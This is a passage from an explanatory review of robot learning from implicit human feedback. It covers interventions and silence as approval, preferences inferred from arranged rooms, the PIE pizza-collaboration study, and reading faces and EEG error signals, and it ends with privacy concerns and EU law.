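The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve VLAs on two-armed robots, and compared it with a similar method without the bonus:

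| Task | Success with the bonus | Success without | Time under human control with the bonus | Time under human control without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% | 25.2% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee results come from only ten trials per method. In simulation, methods that imitate corrections were competitive with Q-OIL when the corrections were perfect, but Q-OIL did better as the corrections got worse. Its main benefit is therefore that it works with the imperfect corrections ordinary supervisors give.

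### What silence is worth

In most recordings, the longest part is the one in which nobody steps in. EIL treats this silence as approval, an idea that is older than the 2020 paper by Spencer and colleagues suggested. One of the paper's reviewers objected that learning from implicit feedback was not new, and pointed to earlier work, including that of Robert Loftin and colleagues. Loftin's team studied trainers who rewarded or punished a learner, and inferred the meaning of silence from each trainer's habits. Silence suggests a mistake if the trainer usually praises good actions and rarely punishes bad ones, but suggests that all is well if the trainer mostly punishes.

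A supervisor who only steps in to stop mistakes is like the second trainer, but silence is still ambiguous if they are not always watching. Suppose 20% of a laundry robot's actions are bad, and its owner stops 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones when she is looking. Out of 1,000 actions, this is what happens if she watches all the time or looks at a random half of the actions:

| | Always watching | Watching half the time |
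|---|---|---|
| Bad actions she stops | 180 | 90 |
| Good actions she stops | 40 | 20 |
| Bad actions she leaves alone | 20 | 110 |
| Good actions she leaves alone | 760 | 780 |
| Chance that a stopped action was bad | 82% | 82% |
| Chance that an action left alone was bad | 2.6% | 12.4% |

A takeover means the same thing even if she sometimes looks away, because she can only take over when she is looking. But silence becomes much less reliable. A robot that treats every silence as approval would mislabel 110 bad actions as good enough instead of 20. If it could detect when she was looking, it could ignore silences while she was looking away, when the chance of a bad action is still 20%.

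Repetition can also help. If the robot repeats the same action in the same situation five times and she never steps in, the chance that the action is bad falls to 1.4%, even if she looks only half the time. This assumes that she is equally likely to be looking each time. If she always leaves the room when the robot starts on the towels, we learn nothing from her silence about them, even after a hundred repetitions.

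People's standards also depend on how good the robot is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts by an arm to put shapes into holes. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the other half. People corrected the better robot more readily, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and leave it alone. They missed 2.8% of the better robot's failures and 11.3% of the worse one's, and unnecessarily corrected 9.8% of the better robot's successful attempts and 2.0% of the worse one's. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

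Together with the robots' failure rates, these figures imply that uncorrected attempts would have failed about 1% of the time with the better robot and 26% with the worse one. They do not support Wang and colleagues' advice to trust silence less when the robot is competent. Silence seems least reliable early on, when a robot still performs poorly and has the most to learn.

The study compared different people rather than following one robot as it improved. But if the same person also becomes stricter over time, EIL would go on treating their early silences as approval of behaviour they would now stop, because it keeps all its old data.

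The participants in that study had nothing to do but watch the robot, and they expected a bonus for every success. An owner with other things to do would probably miss more mistakes. Learning from takeovers and silence saves people the work of labelling the robot's actions, but someone still has to watch it. Supervisors' attention tends to fade when mistakes are rare, and the robot counts every mistake they miss as approved.

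## Learning preferences from the person's own part of the work

A person's actions in their own part of a job are informative even if they aren't watching the robot, unlike a supervisor's silence. But when someone making a pizza sets aside an ingredient the robot handed her, the robot has to work out whether this reflects a preference or has some other cause.

### Reading a room that people have arranged

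A robot can learn from people's actions even if it arrives after they have left, as in the example of the pristine carpet. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm for this. In its main example, a household robot has to reach a door, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Nobody has told the robot to protect the vase, but people have walked through the room without breaking it. They weren't doing this for the robot's benefit, unlike the people who changed the scene in FERRET.

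Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers everything the person could have done before the robot arrived. For each possible reward function, it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have produced the present room:

P(present room | reward function) = Σ P(past that leads to this room | reward function)

It then chooses the reward function that makes the room's current state most likely. It calculates the probabilities with a version of the choice model that takes future rewards into account.

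Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase would break it on 20% of trips through the room, and a person who does care would break it on 1%. After ten trips, the vase has an 11% chance of being intact if the person doesn't care and a 90% chance if they do, so an intact vase is evidence, by about 8 to 1, that the person cares. After one trip, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1.

The robot therefore has to assume how long people have been acting in the room. It also needs to know the effects of every action, since otherwise it could not tell what people caused and what happened by itself. Finally, a designer has to list the features that might matter, such as the number of broken vases. Shah and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and tested the idea only in small grid worlds:

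| What the robot finds | What it infers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| An intact vase on the person's usual route | Broken vases are bad | Walks around the vase |
| A toy train running on its track | Broken trains are bad, but the train's position doesn't matter | Keeps off the train |
| Two apples in a basket near some trees | Apples belong in the basket | Picks more apples |
| A running toy train and one battery missing from the store | The train should keep running | Puts in the other battery |
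| An intact vase far from the person's route | Almost nothing about vases | Breaks the vase |

The robot broke the distant vase because the person would never have gone near it, whether or not she cared about vases. When the robot didn't know where she had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. In the battery example, the robot inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, because either would explain the missing battery. Its mistake about her disliking batteries did no harm in that example.

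If a robot overestimates how long people have been acting, it still learns what not to break, but it can misjudge what they want. If it assumes they had 100 time steps and they collected only two apples, it infers that they have little interest in apples. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving the room as it is, which conflicts with any instruction to change it. Shah and colleagues add the inferred reward to the reward for the instructed task and tune the balance for their tests. An owner who asks a robot to tidy a messy room would want it to give little weight to the preferences it inferred from the mess.

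*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed some of these assumptions by replacing the hand-written features and known effects with learned models. In a physics simulator, the algorithm reproduced a skill from a single snapshot of an agent performing it. However, that agent followed an optimal policy, and people rarely keep their homes in an optimal state.

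*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) applies the idea to tidying. It uses a language model to predict where the user of a partly arranged room would put the remaining objects, without simulating the past. In an online evaluation, 108 people ranked predictions by how well they matched a user's preferences. The method struggled in densely occupied rooms, which are common in real homes.

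### PIE: the same preferences for both partners

A robot that works beside someone can observe the person's choices directly, instead of seeing only their results in the state of a room. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback). In the task, a robot fetches ingredients for a pizza that a person assembles. Both know which toppings belong on it, but the robot doesn't know what order the person prefers or how many ingredients she wants on the shared workspace at once.

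PIE assumes that each partner has a reward function with two parts:

robot's reward = robot's progress + γ × (w · features of the robot's action)

person's reward = person's progress + γ × (w · features of the person's action)

Progress means getting the right toppings onto the pizza. The list w has eight weights: six for the order of ingredients and two for how many are on the workspace. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. γ sets how much preferences count compared with progress.

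The robot can learn from the person's work because the same w appears in both lines. If she puts pepperoni on before cheese, the robot can infer that it should also fetch the pepperoni first. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon describes this as finding an abstraction that links a person's action to similar actions the robot could take.

PIE turns each piece of feedback into a set of accepted actions and a set of rejected ones:

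| What happens | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The person does something | What she did | Everything else she could have done |
| She presses "good job" | What the robot did | Everything else the robot could have done |
| She presses "bad job" | Everything else the robot could have done | What the robot did |

For any guess at the weights, the choice model then gives the probability of the accepted set:

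P(accepted | w) = Σ exp(β · reward) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β · reward) over all actions in both sets

PIE uses the person's reward function and one value of β for her own actions, and the robot's reward function and a possibly different β for button presses. It adjusts the weights to maximize the product of the probabilities of all the feedback so far. It repeats this from many random starting points and averages the results.

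Suppose the robot hands over the cheese before the pepperoni, and the person can either add it or return it. Adding it earns 1 point for progress and returning it earns nothing. If she wants the pepperoni underneath, adding the cheese now also costs her 3 points. With β and γ both set to 1, the calculation is:

| | Reward for adding | Reward for returning | Chance that she returns it |
|---|---|---|---|
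| She wants pepperoni first | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 |
| She doesn't mind | 1 | 0 | 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 |

If she returns the cheese, the odds that she wants pepperoni first rise by a factor of 3.3. If she also presses "bad job", and the robot's only alternative was to fetch the pepperoni, which would have made equal progress, the accepted set has a probability of 0.95 if she wants pepperoni first and 0.50 if she doesn't mind. The odds then rise by another factor of 1.9, for a total factor of 6.2. Returning the cheese is stronger evidence than pressing the button because she gives up progress on the pizza to do it.

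### What the experiments found

Candon and colleagues first ran 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each. They measured error as the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. The average error was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with button presses alone and 0.24 with the person's actions alone. The improvement from combining them was statistically significant compared with either kind alone.

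These averages cover three levels of consistency in the simulated person's actions, with β at 0.1, 1 and 10. The robot always had the correct β for the actions and used the same value for the buttons. But the simulated person pressed the correct button at every step, so β = 0.1 was far too low for the buttons. In that condition, learning from buttons alone had an error of 0.44, which raised its average. In the other two conditions, its error must have averaged about 0.15 or 0.16, compared with 0.08 and 0.09 for the combination. Combining the two kinds of feedback therefore helped in those conditions too, though it reduced the error by less than 0.10.

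The team then recruited 21 people, mostly students, who each made three pizzas with a real robot arm. A small tabletop robot occasionally reminded them to press the buttons.

| | Both | Buttons only | Own actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight error, simulated people | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Weight error, real people | 0.849 | 1.005 | 0.911 |
| Robot actions that conflict with real people's preferences | 36.4% | 46.6% | 33.3% |

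With real people, the type of feedback had no significant overall effect on the weight error (p = 0.07). Buttons alone did significantly worse than the average of the three conditions, but the researchers did not test the conditions against one another. Combining buttons with the person's actions gave the lowest weight error. The person's actions alone led to the fewest conflicts, but the difference of three percentage points is too small to mean much, since the standard errors are about six or seven points. The study gives some reason to prefer people's own actions to button presses, but little evidence that adding buttons helps.

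The errors were also much larger than in simulation. Real people made three pizzas rather than ten, and did not rate the robot at every step. Even with the better kinds of feedback, about a third of the robot's actions would have gone against the person's wishes.

The experiment was easier for the robot than a real kitchen in some ways. Participants chose a preference from a set the researchers had written, and an experimenter went through examples to make sure they understood it. Someone following a rule she has just rehearsed may act more consistently than someone cooking as usual. The robot also started with a feature for every preference in the set.

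The researchers ran the learning afterwards on recorded data, so the robot never adapted during a session. It kept making the same kinds of mistake, so people had more occasions to set things aside than they would have had with a robot that learned. The study also could not show whether people would notice the robot adapting, or change how they worked in response. Candon's 2026 dissertation repeats these results and adds no experiments with PIE.

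### Working out what the person needs next

PIE requires a designer to list the possible actions and features, but a robot can learn to respond to someone's work directly from camera images. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, fine-tuned a VLA on 100 demonstrations in which one person assembled something while another steered the assisting robot. In one task, the robot had to hand over the right bolts and screwdriver for a miniature chair, depending on whether the person had started on the seat or the back. The robot completed every step in all ten test runs. A model without the VLA's broad pretraining managed only one of the two assembly orders.

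The VLA sometimes held out an object before the person was ready. It plans movements in chunks of 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds at the speed of the demonstrations. A chunk that begins just before the person reaches out already contains the handover, although the camera image at its start still shows the person busy with the chair. The robot learns from such examples to start early.

Shorter chunks reduce the problem but can make the robot's movements less smooth. Xu and colleagues instead steer the VLA away from premature movements while it is running, without retraining it. In a study with 16 people assembling a radio, this let the robot carry out more of each chunk. The work was faster and had fewer failures than with a policy that replanned more often.

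The robot in this study learned how to help with a particular job and did not learn each person's preferences, but its mistakes matter for methods that do, such as PIE. If a robot offers the cheese while the person's hands are full, she will put it aside regardless of the topping order she prefers, and PIE could wrongly infer a preference about toppings from bad timing.

### When people's actions mislead the robot

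Besides timing, a person may have many other reasons for an action that the robot has not considered. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) divides people's reasons for arranging household objects into four groups: practical use of space, habit and convenience, which objects belong together, and common sense about what is appropriate. A robot that considers only which objects belong together might find keys in a fruit bowl and conclude that keys belong with fruit.

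Habits are particularly misleading because they are regular. In the choice model, a person who does the same thing every time either has a strong preference or chooses very reliably. But she may keep her keys in a bowl only because she always has, and might be glad if the robot put up a hook.

PIE can account for some constraints because it compares the person's action only with others that were possible at the time. If the pepperoni hasn't arrived, for example, PIE doesn't treat her not using it as a rejection. But it can't account for a constraint missing from the model. If she returned the cheese because the container's lid was stuck, PIE would wrongly interpret that as a preference, much as the laundry robot misinterpreted its owner's avoidance of a leaning stack.

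More data makes this kind of error worse. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) simulated 500 people who each gave a robot one demonstration and then compared ten pairs of movements. One robot lacked a feature for one of the three things people cared about. It performed worse as it received more comparisons, because it interpreted them all as being about the other two.

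People may also want different things from a robot than from themselves, which would break PIE's assumption of shared weights. According to *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a paper on how robots should question people, people prefer self-driving cars to take fewer risks than they take themselves. Someone who chops quickly with her fingers close to the blade would not want a robot to chop that way beside her. Candon told AIhub that she loves cooking and would like a robot just to do the dishes, while someone who hates cooking might want the robot to do all of it. For someone like Candon, cooking more would be a sign that she wants the robot to cook less.

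The assumption is safer for the preferences in the pizza study. Someone who wants pepperoni under the cheese wants it there no matter who adds it, and a crowded workspace is equally annoying no matter which partner crowded it. A designer could limit the shared weights to features like these and learn the other weights from explicit feedback.

### When people are less consistent than the robot assumes

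Even if the robot has the right features, it can misjudge how reliably the person acts on her preferences. Suppose she does want pepperoni first, but one day she is distracted and adds the cheese straight away. How much this misleads the robot depends on the value of β it assumes:

| Assumed β | If she returns the cheese, odds for her true preference | If she adds it by mistake, odds against her true preference |
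|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 485 million to 1 |

With β at 10, the robot becomes almost certain of the wrong answer after a single slip. Two correct choices would bring it back to even odds, but until then it would act confidently on a preference she doesn't have. With β at 0.1, it barely learns from anything she does, so a slip does little damage.

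In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) showed that this asymmetry is general. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the model's probability for that choice under her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward function fits her choices at least as well as any other, whatever the assumed β. They therefore recommend erring on the low side when β can't be estimated well.

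The pizza simulations gave a similar result. When Candon and colleagues gave the robot the wrong β for the person's actions, the weight error rose, especially if the person was inconsistent (β = 1) and the robot assumed she was reliable (β = 10). The β for the buttons mattered less. The average error was 0.10 with the better value and 0.12 with the worse one.

Adjusting β cannot correct every kind of human error, because β represents mistakes as random. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases and compared a β fitted to their behaviour with a default of 1. The fitted value helped when people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one given the exact bias.

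### Combining feedback channels

PIE takes its accepted and rejected sets from *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023), a system that chooses both what to ask a person and how to ask it. The robot can request a demonstration, ask for a correction to a movement, offer two movements to compare, or ask whether one movement is good or bad. For each possible question, it estimates how much the answer would narrow down the weights on average. It can also account for how much effort answering takes.

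In three of the four simulated tasks, the robot first asked for a demonstration and then mostly for comparisons. When the researchers assigned a cost of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a good-or-bad rating, the robot asked for ratings more often. Averaged over the tasks, INQUIRE learned better than robots that used only one type of question or always asked for three demonstrations and then comparisons.

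A simulated teacher answered every question with the best answer available, and INQUIRE used a β of 20 for every type of question. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes differ by type of feedback. An imperfect demonstration may still complete the task, but a wrong button press conveys the opposite of what the person meant. They recommend a separate β for each type of feedback.

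A single β is risky because it also determines how much each channel counts when the two disagree. Suppose a robot assumes a β of 10 for the person's actions and 1 for her button presses. In the pizza example, one handful of cheese added absent-mindedly would then outweigh 31 correct presses of "bad job". That would be right if her actions were that reliable, but someone who is cooking while talking to a friend probably presses the button more carefully than she adds cheese.

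Ghosal and colleagues also found that β affects which type of question a robot should ask. A person giving a demonstration chooses from many options, so a reliable person's choice conveys a lot. An unreliable person may choose an option that reveals nothing, in which case a comparison between two well-chosen options is more informative. A robot that always starts with demonstrations could therefore waste people's effort. Assuming a low β is not always safe either. In one simulation, people were very reliable at comparisons, and a robot that underestimated their reliability asked worse questions.

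In a test of this, seven people steered a simulated agent with deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of routes. Fitting a separate β to each person's demonstrations and comparisons improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose which type of feedback to request. These results show that separate values can matter, but the sample was small and the task was designed to make demonstrations difficult, so it is unclear how much they would matter in a home.

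To estimate β, the robot needs examples of people acting on known preferences. Ghosal and colleagues assigned people goals, and the pizza study used a practice pizza with an assigned preference to fit each participant's two values. This works less well for implicit feedback than for buttons, because a person following an assigned preference is not acting for her own purposes and is probably paying more attention than she usually would.

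*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the common model to six channels, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, using the scheme that Jeon and colleagues introduced. But sharing a model doesn't resolve conflicts between channels. PIE multiplies all the feedback together, so the robot follows whichever signals the model treats as strongest, without considering why they disagree. Candon lists handling such conflicts as an open problem, along with how a robot should express its confidence in different signals. If the person adds the cheese and then presses "bad job", the robot's most useful response might be to ask her what she meant.

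## Reading faces, gaze and brain signals

If a robot hands over the cheese too early, the person making the pizza may frown before she sets the cheese aside or reaches for a feedback button. A robot that could read the frown would learn of its mistake sooner. But at best, an involuntary frown gives the robot the same information as a "bad job" button.

Nobody can write down in advance how much reward a raised eyebrow stands for, but a computer can try to learn it in two stages:

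1. People watch a robot whose behaviour has a known score while a camera records them. A neural network learns to predict the score from their reactions.
2. The robot then does a job for which it has no score. The network estimates one from the reactions of whoever is watching, and the robot uses the estimates to choose or train its behaviour.

### From a taxi game to a robot arm

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, proposed this method and tested it with facial expressions and head movements. In the first stage, 17 people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' own pay rose and fell with these earnings. They knew the researchers were recording their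 reactions, but nobody asked them to teach the taxi. The taxi switched at random between chasing passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, which gave participants plenty to react to.

The network learned to predict from a person's face whether the taxi had just earned 6, lost 1 or lost 5. It received no information about the taxi, so that it could later be used in other tasks.

To learn which objects are good, the system considers all six ways of matching the three rewards to the three types of object. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and, from the person's reaction, the network gives +6 a probability of 0.60, −1 a probability of 0.25 and −5 a probability of 0.15. The probability that passengers are worth +6 rises from 0.33 to 0.60. After a second identical reaction, it rises to 0.81.

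Six of the researchers first tried the network's task themselves. They watched the participants' faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the objects from best to worst. Scores are given as Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the right order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The researchers averaged 0.21, and only one, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than guessing. The network also did significantly better than guessing on new recordings of the same 17 people.

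Cui and colleagues then tested the method live, with a taxi that changed its driving in response to the faces of ten new people. Because of the pandemic, these were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home. The taxi did better than random driving with nine of them. With seven, it came to favour a set of rewards that leads to the best driving, though it was confident in only three cases.

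For the final test, 14 of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin meant only for cans. A network trained on faces from the taxi game scored eight arm movements from the participants' faces. When the researchers averaged the scores over all viewers, the resulting ranking correlated with the true one (tau = 0.70, p = 0.034), so the method transferred from a game to a robot. But the network had already trained on these people's faces, and the result pools reactions from up to 14 viewers per movement, while a household robot usually has one or two.

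### Which action caused the frown?

In the taxi recordings, reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some started before the event because people could see the crash coming. If a robot does something new every two seconds, a frown could be a reaction to any of three actions.

To handle this, the taxi network classified each event from a fixed length of video that began at the event, so its output always came late. This worked because long stretches of uneventful driving separated the crashes and pickups. When the researchers tried to estimate a value for every step, the network memorised its training data and failed on new recordings. They suspect this happened because people's faces look almost the same at neighbouring steps, even when one step is good and the other bad. For the robot arm, they scored each movement as a whole instead of trying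 to find the moment the person reacted to.

In *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (Hayes, Moosaei and Riek, 2016), eleven people taught a small humanoid robot to dance the Hokey Pokey, and the robot made mistakes on purpose. People sometimes reacted late or ignored a mistake, so the researchers had to make a similar compromise and match reactions to the whole sequence for an arm or leg instead of to individual mistakes.

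People can take much longer to react outside the laboratory. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks without an experimenter present. On average, people reacted 18.8 seconds after they could first have noticed an error. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so some very late reactions must have raised the average.

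By the time a person reacts, the robot may have done several other things. In one case, it dropped the coffee capsule, made the motion of inserting it anyway, closed the machine and brewed plain hot water. People reacted again to nearly two-thirds of the errors that continued like this. Someone who frowns at the cup of hot water is reacting to the missing capsule, but a robot that links the frown to its most recent action would learn that it should not have delivered the cup.

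### How well computers spot mistakes from reactions

Since 2024, an annual contest called ERR@HRI has invited teams to detect robot errors from people's behaviour. The first edition used 89 sessions in which 23 people talked to a robotic well-being coach. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the second, which used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The robots interrupted people, failed to answer or misunderstood them 414 times, and people did not always react.

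The organisers' model used facial expressions, head movements, voice and words. On people who were not in its training data, it caught 40% of the robots' errors and raised 163 false alarms. Its F1 score of 0.24 implies nearly five false alarms for every error it caught. It did worse at detecting when users were trying to interrupt and correct the robot, catching 29% of cases. Its accuracy on that task was 97%, but a model that never detected anything would score about as well, because only about 3% of the three-second windows contained such a case. Two teams beat the organisers' model.

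The latest edition, which Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) describe in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*, supplied raw webcam video instead of ready-made measurements. It had two main tasks:

- **Detecting a failure.** The model has to tell whether a person is watching a video of a failure or one in which nothing goes wrong. The organisers' model had a macro F1 score, which averages over both answers, of 0.502. A model that always answered "failure" would have scored 0.465.
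- **Anticipating one.** People watched videos that stopped just before the outcome, and the model has to tell from their faces whether they expected things to go well or badly. The organisers' model scored 0.564 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the organisers' model on at least one task, but the contest paper doesn't give their scores. The organisers' results show that standard image-recognition networks get very little information from webcam video of a stranger's face. The participants were also watching videos of other people's mishaps, so they had less reason to react than if the mishaps had affected them.

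### Why the same face can mean different things

People reacted to 42 of the coffee robot's 43 errors. Detecting errors from reactions is still hard, because detection depends on how likely a reaction is to mean an error, which that figure doesn't measure.

| Behaviour | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
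| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

The two columns count different things, since a visit lasted more than five minutes on average and a first reaction to an error lasted about ten seconds. Even so, a smile is clearly poor evidence of whether the robot has made a mistake. Smiles were also common in the taxi recordings but had no strong link to either good or bad events. Some earlier systems treated every smile as praise. Grimaces are much better evidence, but they accompanied only about a fifth of the errors. Putting the cup in place for the robot is even better evidence, though it is a task action, like those in the pizza study, rather than an expression.

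People also react to things that are not errors. Some visitors thought the coffee robot had made a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly or took two cups, though it was designed to do both. Others cheered when it succeeded at a step it had previously got wrong.

Psychologists have found similar problems with reading emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, situations and individuals. The same expression can also accompany different emotions, and a scowl may just mean that someone is concentrating.

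People in the dancing lessons clearly differed in how much they reacted. Three of the 11 hardly reacted, even to mistakes they had noticed, while one reacted more than twice as often as average. Hayes and colleagues found it very difficult to predict whether those three would call the robot's dance correct, but fairly easy for the expressive person.

The same person's expressions also change over time. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides recordings of 72 people playing Space Invaders with a Nao robot and 40 people posing for a robot photographer. In the game, people's faces moved more when the robot first came over to help than when it did so in the last two games. The robot also helped at different times in the later games, so novelty may not explain the whole difference. With the photographer, expressiveness rose during the few robot actions before each photo but declined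 slightly over the whole session, though this trend was weak. A robot calibrated on its owner's reactions in the first week could mistake boredom for satisfaction by the tenth.

### Calibration and context

Despite these findings, a robot might still learn from people's faces without knowing what they feel. The taxi network predicted a score directly from facial movements, without classifying faces as happy or angry. Similarly, *ReactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's reactions to videos, is meant for linking observable events to observable reactions, and its ethics statement excludes inferring private mental states. This approach avoids having to define emotions, but a smile still won't help a network tell good events from bad ones if it accompanies both equally often.

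A second approach is to calibrate the system to each person. In *Why the face?* (Parreira, Bremers and colleagues, 2025), people wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that filmed the chin and cheeks from below. They watched videos of human errors, robot errors and uneventful scenes. The best model using the neckband footage identified reactions to errors with 66% accuracy on people it had not trained on, compared with 61% for the best model using measurements from an ordinary camera. A model that always answered "no error" would have been right about 58% of the time.

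When the researchers instead trained a model on 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy rose to 85%, which suggests that each person reacts fairly consistently. But the 5% was a random sample from the same session, so the model had probably trained on moments very similar to those in the test. It might do less well the following week or with a different kind of mistake. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success within individuals, but its models were not tested on new people. Calibrating a robot to one person at home would also require someone to tell it which moments were mistakes, which is explicit feedback.

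Context could help a robot work out which of the remaining reactions are about its errors. If the owner frowns while looking at her phone, the frown is probably not about the laundry, so a robot that tracks her gaze could ignore it. Stiber and colleagues suggest using gaze and an analysis of the scene to identify what people are reacting to, and giving more weight to reactions that several people share. They have not built such a system for the coffee robot, although they cite laboratory studies in which context improved detection. Groups at the coffee machine also volunteered information aloud about 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for people on their own.

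### Brain responses to a mistake

An *error-related potential* is a small change in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices a mistake, including someone else's. *Electroencephalography* (EEG) can record it through electrodes on the scalp. The signal usually appears within half a second, as a short dip, a short peak and a longer dip. Its shape is similar in different people, and it doesn't depend on how expressive they are. Its regular timing makes it easier than a frown to match to a particular action, provided the system knows exactly when the person could see the mistake.

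Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), used this signal to correct a Baxter robot's choice between two objects:

1. A light showed the person which object was the right one.
2. Baxter moved its arm sideways towards one of the objects, picking the right one 70% of the time. A switch under the arm registered the instant it moved.
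3. The system recorded 0.8 seconds of brain activity and then took up to 30 milliseconds to decide whether it contained an error signal.
4. If it did, Baxter switched to the other object. Otherwise it carried on.

The results for live control come from only four of the twelve participants. Seven others watched a robot they could not influence, and the researchers excluded one who had been meditating. In a later analysis of the four participants' recordings, with more data and no time limit, the system judged 64% of trials correctly, compared with 56% for chance, and it did worse live. Baxter's first choice was right 70% of the time, so a robot that ignored the brain signals would have ended up with the right object more often than one that used them. This is partly because the researchers set the system to accept more false alarms so that it would miss fewer mistakes, which makes sense if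 a missed mistake could injure someone.

People's brains also responded when Baxter misread their brain signals, and this second signal was about twice as large as the first. In cases where Baxter's first choice had been right, the later analysis detected the second signal with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% for chance. A robot could use this signal to switch its choice again, but the team did not try this live.

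A robot can also learn from rewards based on error signals. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), a simulated arm learned to move a can past four obstacles. A network estimated the probability that an EEG segment contained an error signal, and the arm received 1 minus that probability as a reward. The system combined this reward with rewards for the task itself.

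| Reward during training | Success rate late in training | Path efficiency (1 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Only for success, with penalties for collisions | 0% | 0.60 |
| Task rewards plus brain signals | 39% | 0.59 |
| Task rewards plus a hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path | 54% | 0.74 |

Kim and colleagues call the last two results comparable. They may be right, since the success rates varied widely between runs, but the hand-designed reward did better on average on both measures.

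During training, the system replayed signals from an earlier public dataset in which 12 people had watched a real robot do unexpected things, so nobody was watching this arm. The simulation presumably needed its own rule for which movements counted as mistakes. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from error signals even when the network often misreads them. It doesn't show that people would produce clear signals while watching an arm drift gradually towards a bottle, a mistake with no obvious starting point. The study also didn't test button presses, so it gives no reason to prefer electrodes to a button.

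### What the person still has to do

Implicit feedback takes a person's attention, because they have to watch the robot before they can react to it. Cui and colleagues describe this feedback as requiring no extra effort because people react anyway, but that is true only of the reaction itself.

The taxi study kept people's attention by putting them in an isolated room and tying their pay to the result. The researchers acknowledge that people in real settings are often busy with their own tasks. At the coffee machine, people used their phones in 38% of visits, and the phones often hid their faces. Returning visitors also tended to walk away or do something else while the robot worked, so it couldn't read their faces.

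Sensors also take effort to set up and use. The sessions with Baxter took about an hour and a half, including fitting the electrode cap, and the first 50 trials served only to train the system. Curtains blocked distractions, and participants began each trial by looking at a fixed point. The neckband needed about five minutes of calibration, and the researchers had to exclude five of 30 participants, for reasons including large earrings and badly adjusted cameras. Few people would wear either device to correct a robot folding their laundry, but someone who cannot easily speak or press a button might find it worthwhile. Kim and colleagues name assistive technology as one possible use.

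People also have to accept being recorded. Visitors to the coffee robot crossed a taped line and consented on a screen. In a kitchen without such a line, a robot that watches its owner's face will also record her guests, who may not have consented. The taxi researchers warn that others could use the same method without consent, for example to infer people's beliefs from how they react to political messages.

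### What European law allows

In the European Union, the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions and voice patterns. It doesn't apply in every setting, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, so a household robot that reads its owner's face is outside it. It is less clear whether the ban applies when the robot reads the face of a paid cleaner, because the house is the cleaner's workplace.

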